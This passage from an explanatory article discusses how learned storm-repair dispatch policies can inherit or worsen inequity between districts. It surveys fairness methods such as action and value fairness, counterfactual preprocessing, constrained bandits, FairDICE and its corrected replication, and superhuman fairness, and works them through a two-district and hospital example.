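| Nearest region next | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| Route optimiser | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| Best earlier learning method | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| New method | 45.8 | 8.7 |

The route optimiser only minimises travel and repair time, but it achieved more than two thirds of the new method's reduction in inequity. The nearest-region rule also ignores requests, yet it barely reduced inequity, so the city probably needs to do more than stop ranking regions by requests. The optimiser's result may depend on where Tallahassee's poorer regions lie, and a similar program could make inequity worse in another city.

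The new method's score of 8.7 exceeds the limit of 8 because the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The limit also needs to be justified, since it would allow one income group to wait about eight hours longer than another. The results come from a simulation of one crew in one city, whereas a real utility has many crews working at once after a hurricane.

The study shows that the city's log reflects a flawed rule, but it doesn't show that a learned policy would inherit the flaw. None of its systems learned to copy the order in which the city made repairs. They used repair times from the records and were trained in the simulator. A policy trained to imitate the city's decisions, with access to the number of requests, would probably learn to follow that number, but the researchers didn't train one.

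### A direct test of inheritance

Neither the Tallahassee study nor the research on outage disparities trained a system on dispatchers' choices and then checked whether it favoured the same districts. A utility that recorded every open job at the time of each assignment could run this test.

It would first find pairs of jobs that were open at the same moment, one in a richer district and one in a poorer one, and alike in everything the repair rules mention. Let s_D be the share of pairs in which the dispatchers put the richer district first. The utility would then train a system on some of the storms, show it similar pairs from the others, and calculate the same share, s_L, for the system. A simple measure of how much of the preference carries over is

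(s_L − 0.5) / (s_D − 0.5).

A score of 1 means that the system favours the richer district exactly as much as the dispatchers did, and 0 means that it has no preference. In the original two-district log, a clone that samples its actions scores 1, and one that always takes the most likely action scores 1.67. A learner scores 0.33 if it receives a reward of 1 for starting in B and a penalty of λ = 1 for departing from the log. With λ = 0.5 it scores −0.5, which means that it favours B.

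But a high score wouldn't prove that the preference came from the dispatchers. A system rewarded only for calls closed would always start in A even if the dispatchers had treated the districts equally. The utility therefore has to vary how often A comes first in the log and keep everything else the same. From its 1,000 rows it could draw four training logs of 400 rows each, in which A comes first 320, 280, 240 and 200 times. If the system's preference for A weakens as A's share of the log falls, the system inherits it from the log. If the system still favours A after training on the log split 200 to 200, the preference comes from somewhere else, such as the reward or a gap in the records. The utility should check the system's probabilities as well as its final choices, because a clone that takes the most likely action would choose A every time with any of the first three logs.

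In the hospital version of the example, the formula fails if the utility compares only jobs without a hospital. The dispatchers have no preference among those jobs, so s_D is 0.5 and the formula divides by zero. A clone that lacks the hospital column still chooses A 80% of the time. The utility should therefore report both shares, to show any preference that the system has and the dispatchers didn't. It could also check the whole test by running it on records from a simulated dispatcher with a known rule.

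The number of real pairs would limit the precision. The utility would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that dispatchers favour the richer district 55% of the time instead of 50%. The trained system is easier to examine, since engineers can run it on as many invented pairs as they like.

### The goals of newer dispatch systems

*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, from 2026, doesn't learn its priorities from dispatchers at all. Its designers wrote the reward themselves:

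reward = −α(energy not supplied) − β(travel) − γ(idle time) − η(violations) + κ(critical loads restored).

Critical loads include clinics, water pumps and shelters. In 300 simulated storms on two standard test networks, the learned system left a median of 28 megawatt-hours unsupplied, compared with 44 for a rule that picks the most valuable repair per hour. An optimisation program left 30 but took about 30 seconds per plan, compared with eight milliseconds for the learned system. Another system, trained to imitate an optimisation program, left 33 and performed worse in unfamiliar storms.

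The reward has no term for fairness between districts, and the energy term can favour richer ones. Suppose each home in A uses two kilowatts and each home in B uses one. If the crew starts in A, A's 100 homes miss 200 kilowatt-hours in one hour and B's miss 200 over two hours, for a total of 400. If it starts in B, the total is 500. A system that minimises unsupplied energy would always start in A, even if it had never seen a dispatcher's choice. Its designers would have stated this objective explicitly, but they might not have noticed that it ranks homes by how much electricity they use.

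*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) makes fairness an explicit goal. Its method isn't trained on dispatchers' choices either. It divides the territory into one area per crew and adjusts the boundaries until every crew can expect the same workload, including faults that haven't happened yet. Within each area, it looks for the route that minimises total waiting and repair time. This should prevent one crew from having eight faults while its neighbours have none.

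The estimates of future faults come from historical records, so under-recording can distort the boundaries. If A and B each have 60 faults but only 40 of B's are recorded, an equal split would give two crews 50 recorded faults each. One crew would actually have 50 faults, all in A, while the other would have 70, with ten in A and 60 in B. Even with perfect records, equal work for crews doesn't guarantee equal waits for residents, since an area may have more homes per fault or longer roads.

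### Fair actions and fair outcomes

Designers who want a fair policy first have to decide whether to equalise what the policy does or what happens to people as a result. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, train policies of both kinds on records of possibly discriminatory decisions. Their "action fairness" requires the policy's decision to be statistically independent of group membership. Their "value fairness" concerns the average outcome V_s(π) that policy π achieves for each group s. One version limits the difference between groups, and the other makes the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. To limit the difference, they solve

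maximise V(π) − λ · max |V_s(π) − V_s′(π)|,

where V(π) is the average outcome for everyone, the maximum runs over all pairs of groups, and λ sets how much equality is worth.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose that a repair really does take two hours in B and one in A.

| Goal | How often A comes first | Average wait in A (hours) | Average wait in B (hours) | Average wait, all homes (hours) |
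|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average wait | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Fair actions | 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Fair outcomes | 33% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

With the formula above, the policy always starts in A if λ is below 1/6 and equalises the waits if λ is above 1/6. A small increase in λ, a number few people outside the engineering team would ever see, could therefore cut B's wait from three hours to two and a third.

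In a simulation of 3,000 credit decisions, Frauen and colleagues found that action fairness, which requires a policy to treat two groups alike, can badly harm the group it might seem to protect. An unrestricted policy achieved an average outcome of 0.74 for one group and 1.46 for the other. Action fairness reduced the first group's outcome to about 0.01 and left the second group's almost unchanged, probably because the policy then mostly does what suits the larger group.

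When the policy also had to give the worst-off group the best possible outcome, both groups scored 0.73. The first group did much better than under action fairness alone but no better than under the unrestricted policy, while the second lost half of what it had, which illustrates the classic complaint that equality can level people down.

Frauen and colleagues prove that when actions aren't required to be fair, some unrestricted optimal policy does as well as possible for the worst-off group, because it can choose the best action for each group separately. That result doesn't apply to storm repairs, because sending the only crew to A makes B wait. In the table, the policy with the shortest average wait is the worst of the three for B.

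The conflict was much milder in data from Oregon, which offered about 30,000 low-income adults free health insurance in 2008. Frauen and colleagues trained policies to decide who should receive it, aiming to reduce medical costs. Action fairness lowered the correlation between gender and the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015, while the policy's estimated value fell only from 0.137 to 0.130.

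### Correcting the data before training

Another approach corrects the records and leaves the learning method unchanged. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) aim for decisions that would be the same if a person had belonged to a different group, all else being equal. They can't simply reuse the person's recorded features for this comparison, because group membership may have affected those features.

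Suppose an outage leads to an average of 10 calls in A and 6 in B. The method estimates how many calls a fault would have produced in the other district by subtracting its own district's average and adding the other's. A fault in B with 8 calls would have had 8 − 6 + 10 = 12 in A, and a fault in A with 12 calls would have had 8 in B. Both faults have the same pair of numbers, 12 for A and 8 for B, so a policy that uses only the pair has to treat them alike.

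In a long storm, today's backlog depends on yesterday's, so Wang and colleagues make this correction one step at a time. They assume that nothing unrecorded influences both decisions and results, and that the effect of group membership can simply be added or subtracted. The second assumption fails if B's residents make 60% as many calls as A's for any fault. Eight calls in B then correspond to about 13 in A, not the 12 given by the correction, and the error grows with larger faults.

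The utility also has to decide which differences to remove. The correction makes sense if people in B call less because they can't get through, but it adds outages that didn't happen if they call less because faults there affect fewer homes. The utility can't tell which is true from the data without a causal explanation of the difference.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a 12-week programme for 207 patients at risk of opioid misuse. Each week, a learning system gave each patient a short recorded call, a longer one, or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The researchers cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so a system that relies on reported pain could give them less time with counsellors, just as a repair system could miss an outage that nobody reports.

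Under a policy that used ethnicity, an estimated 39% of decisions would change if the patient's ethnicity were different. The figure was 21% for a policy that left ethnicity out and 16% for the new method, so leaving it out achieved most of the improvement. All three policies had an estimated value of about 57, but choosing calls at random scored 56.5. We therefore can't learn much from these data about how much value a fairer policy would lose where good decisions matter more.

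Their definition takes past decisions as given. If district B has waited longest in every storm for ten years, the method treats the districts alike from now on but doesn't put B first to make up for it. A stricter definition would also require the policy to correct for past decisions, which would lower average results further.

### Limiting the gap between groups

A policy can increase inequality even if the log contains no preference at all. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on actions that a program had chosen at random. A contextual bandit is a learning problem with a single decision per case. In one dataset, the task was to predict the grades of students, grouped by their parents' education. Random choices were right 24% of the time for one group and 22% for the other. After training, the figures were 69% and 56%. The policy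 can't have inherited the larger gap, because the logged actions were random. The gap grew because the policy maximised average accuracy, which was easier to raise for one group.

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to maximise the average reward subject to a limit:

maximise V(π), subject to |V_0(π) − V_1(π)| ≤ ε.

During training, the method gives more weight to the group that is doing worse and less to the other. If this adjustment becomes too large, the better-off group's weight turns negative, and training would actively worsen that group's results to achieve equality.

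They also used the method to choose when to remind patients to collect their prescriptions. In the records, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. An unrestricted policy raised the estimated rates to 80% for women and 73% for men, and the constrained policy raised them to 79% and 75%.

In that case the constrained policy returned the gap to the four points already in the records. Guo and colleagues suggest that users could deliberately set ε to the existing gap, so that a new policy is not allowed to be more unequal than the old one. This is a reasonable safeguard if the old gap was acceptable. In the two-district log, residents of B waited 36 minutes longer on average, so the same choice of ε would allow a new policy to continue the dispatchers' favouritism.

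### A correction that was only a clone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, let the designer choose how much a gain for a badly served group should count. Their method gives each objective i, such as good service for one district, a long-run reward J_i, and solves

maximise Σ u(J_i) − β · (distance from the logged behaviour).

With u(x) = x, only the total matters. With u(x) = ln x, a gain counts for more when the reward is small, and other choices of u give nearly all the weight to the worst-off group. The last term pulls the policy towards past practice, so it works against the correction when the log is biased.

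In a small test, a simulated agent had to choose between three goals, using 300 runs of random movement as its log. When it maximised total reward, it went to the nearest goal. When it used the logarithm instead, it visited all three about equally, and total reward fell by only about 5%. Its equality score, where 1 means perfect equality, rose from 0.50 to 0.996.

FairDICE also seemed to work on harder tasks with continuous movements, but Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found a mistake in the code. The method should weight each logged action so that the policy copies good actions more and bad ones less. For the continuous tasks, the code multiplied every weight by every action's log-probability and summed the results, instead of matching each weight to its own action. All the actions therefore counted equally, and the policy became an ordinary clone of the logged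 behavior.

In the two-district log, if each start in B has four times the weight of a start in A, the corrected policy should choose each district half the time. With the coding mistake, it would choose A 80% of the time, as the dispatchers did, while its designers believed they had removed the bias.

The original team confirmed the error. The error had also made the method look unusually reliable, because changing β had almost no effect on a system that didn't use the weights. After fixing the code, Adema and colleagues found that FairDICE could learn fair policies that a clone couldn't, and that most of the theoretical claims held up in simple settings. But the results now depended heavily on β, and they found no clear rule for choosing it without testing the policy. A utility can't do that safely during a storm, but it could at least compare any corrected system with a plain clone of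 the same log and, if the two make the same choices, investigate why.

### Better than people on every measure

All of these methods require someone to decide how much efficiency to give up for fairness. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, try to avoid the question by looking for a system that is at least as good as human decision-makers on every chosen measure at once. They call a system γ-superhuman if

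P(the system's errors and unfairness ≤ the humans', on every measure) ≥ γ.

With γ = 0.9, for instance, the system would have to match or beat the human decisions on every measure at least 90% of the time. Training penalises the system for each measure on which it fails to beat the human decisions by a margin. Memarrast and colleagues tested the idea on standard datasets about income and criminal justice, using artificial decision-makers that made random errors. The system's advantage over these decision-makers grew quickly as the errors increased.

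This approach assumes that people's decisions roughly reflect the right balance and are merely inconsistent. If dispatchers consistently favour A, beating them is too easy. A policy that starts in A 79% of the time meets the definition of beating them because it has the same average wait and reduces the gap between districts from 36 minutes to about 35. The required margin would demand a larger improvement, but that improvement would still be measured against the dispatchers' record.

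The choice of measures matters just as much. If the utility adds calls closed to the list, the 79% policy no longer qualifies, because it closes 9.16 calls per storm and the dispatchers closed 9.2. Every policy that sends the crew to B more often closes fewer calls, so no correction can beat the dispatchers on every measure. The normative question is now which measures to include, rather than how large λ should be.

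### When the hospital is in district A

The most serious practical objection to these corrections is that some differences between groups are justified. In the hospital version of the example, A's residents waited less on average only because dispatchers put the hospital first. A correction based only on district could remove the hospital's priority.

The table shows the effect each requirement would have in the example's 1,000 storms. Where the system has information about the hospital, it gives the hospital as much priority as the requirement allows.

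| Requirement | A first, with hospital (600) | A first, no hospital (400) | Hospital has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dispatchers) | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| Equal average waits, system doesn't know about the hospital | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Equal average waits, system knows about the hospital | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Gap of at most 12 minutes, system knows about the hospital | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal treatment only in storms without a hospital | 600 | 200 | 0 |

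If each repair takes an hour, equal waits require A to come first in exactly 500 storms. The system must then make the hospital wait at least 100 times, even if it sends the crew to B first whenever the hospital doesn't need repairs. Frauen and colleagues' action fairness has the same effect here, because it excludes features correlated with the group, and the hospital is always in A.

A limit of 12 minutes would protect the hospital, but people in A would always come second when no hospital was involved. Some would accept this as a way to make up for other storms, when people in A benefit from living near the hospital. Others would say it punishes them for the hospital's location.

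The last row is closest to what the dispatchers did. The utility states the reasons that justify treating cases differently, and requires equal treatment only among cases that are alike in those respects. It could also put the hospital's priority into the reward, as the event-driven dispatcher does with critical loads, or make it a fixed rule that the learned policy can't override. Residents could then see the priority and argue about it separately from the rest of the policy.

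The list of accepted reasons is therefore very important. If the utility added "number of telephone reports" to the list, it would excuse the disadvantage it wanted to remove. Even the hospital is a complicated case. The city may have built it in A because A was richer, but its patients may come from both districts, and an average of the waits in people's homes leaves them out. If the utility counted patients as a separate group, a policy that prioritized the worst-off group might put the hospital first without a special exception.

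All of this depends on the utility knowing where the hospital is. If the utility sees the 80% for A, assumes prejudice and forces an even split, the hospital has to wait in 300 storms (second row of the table), compared with 120 under an uncorrected clone that samples its actions. Before deciding what to correct, the utility should therefore ask its dispatchers what they knew.
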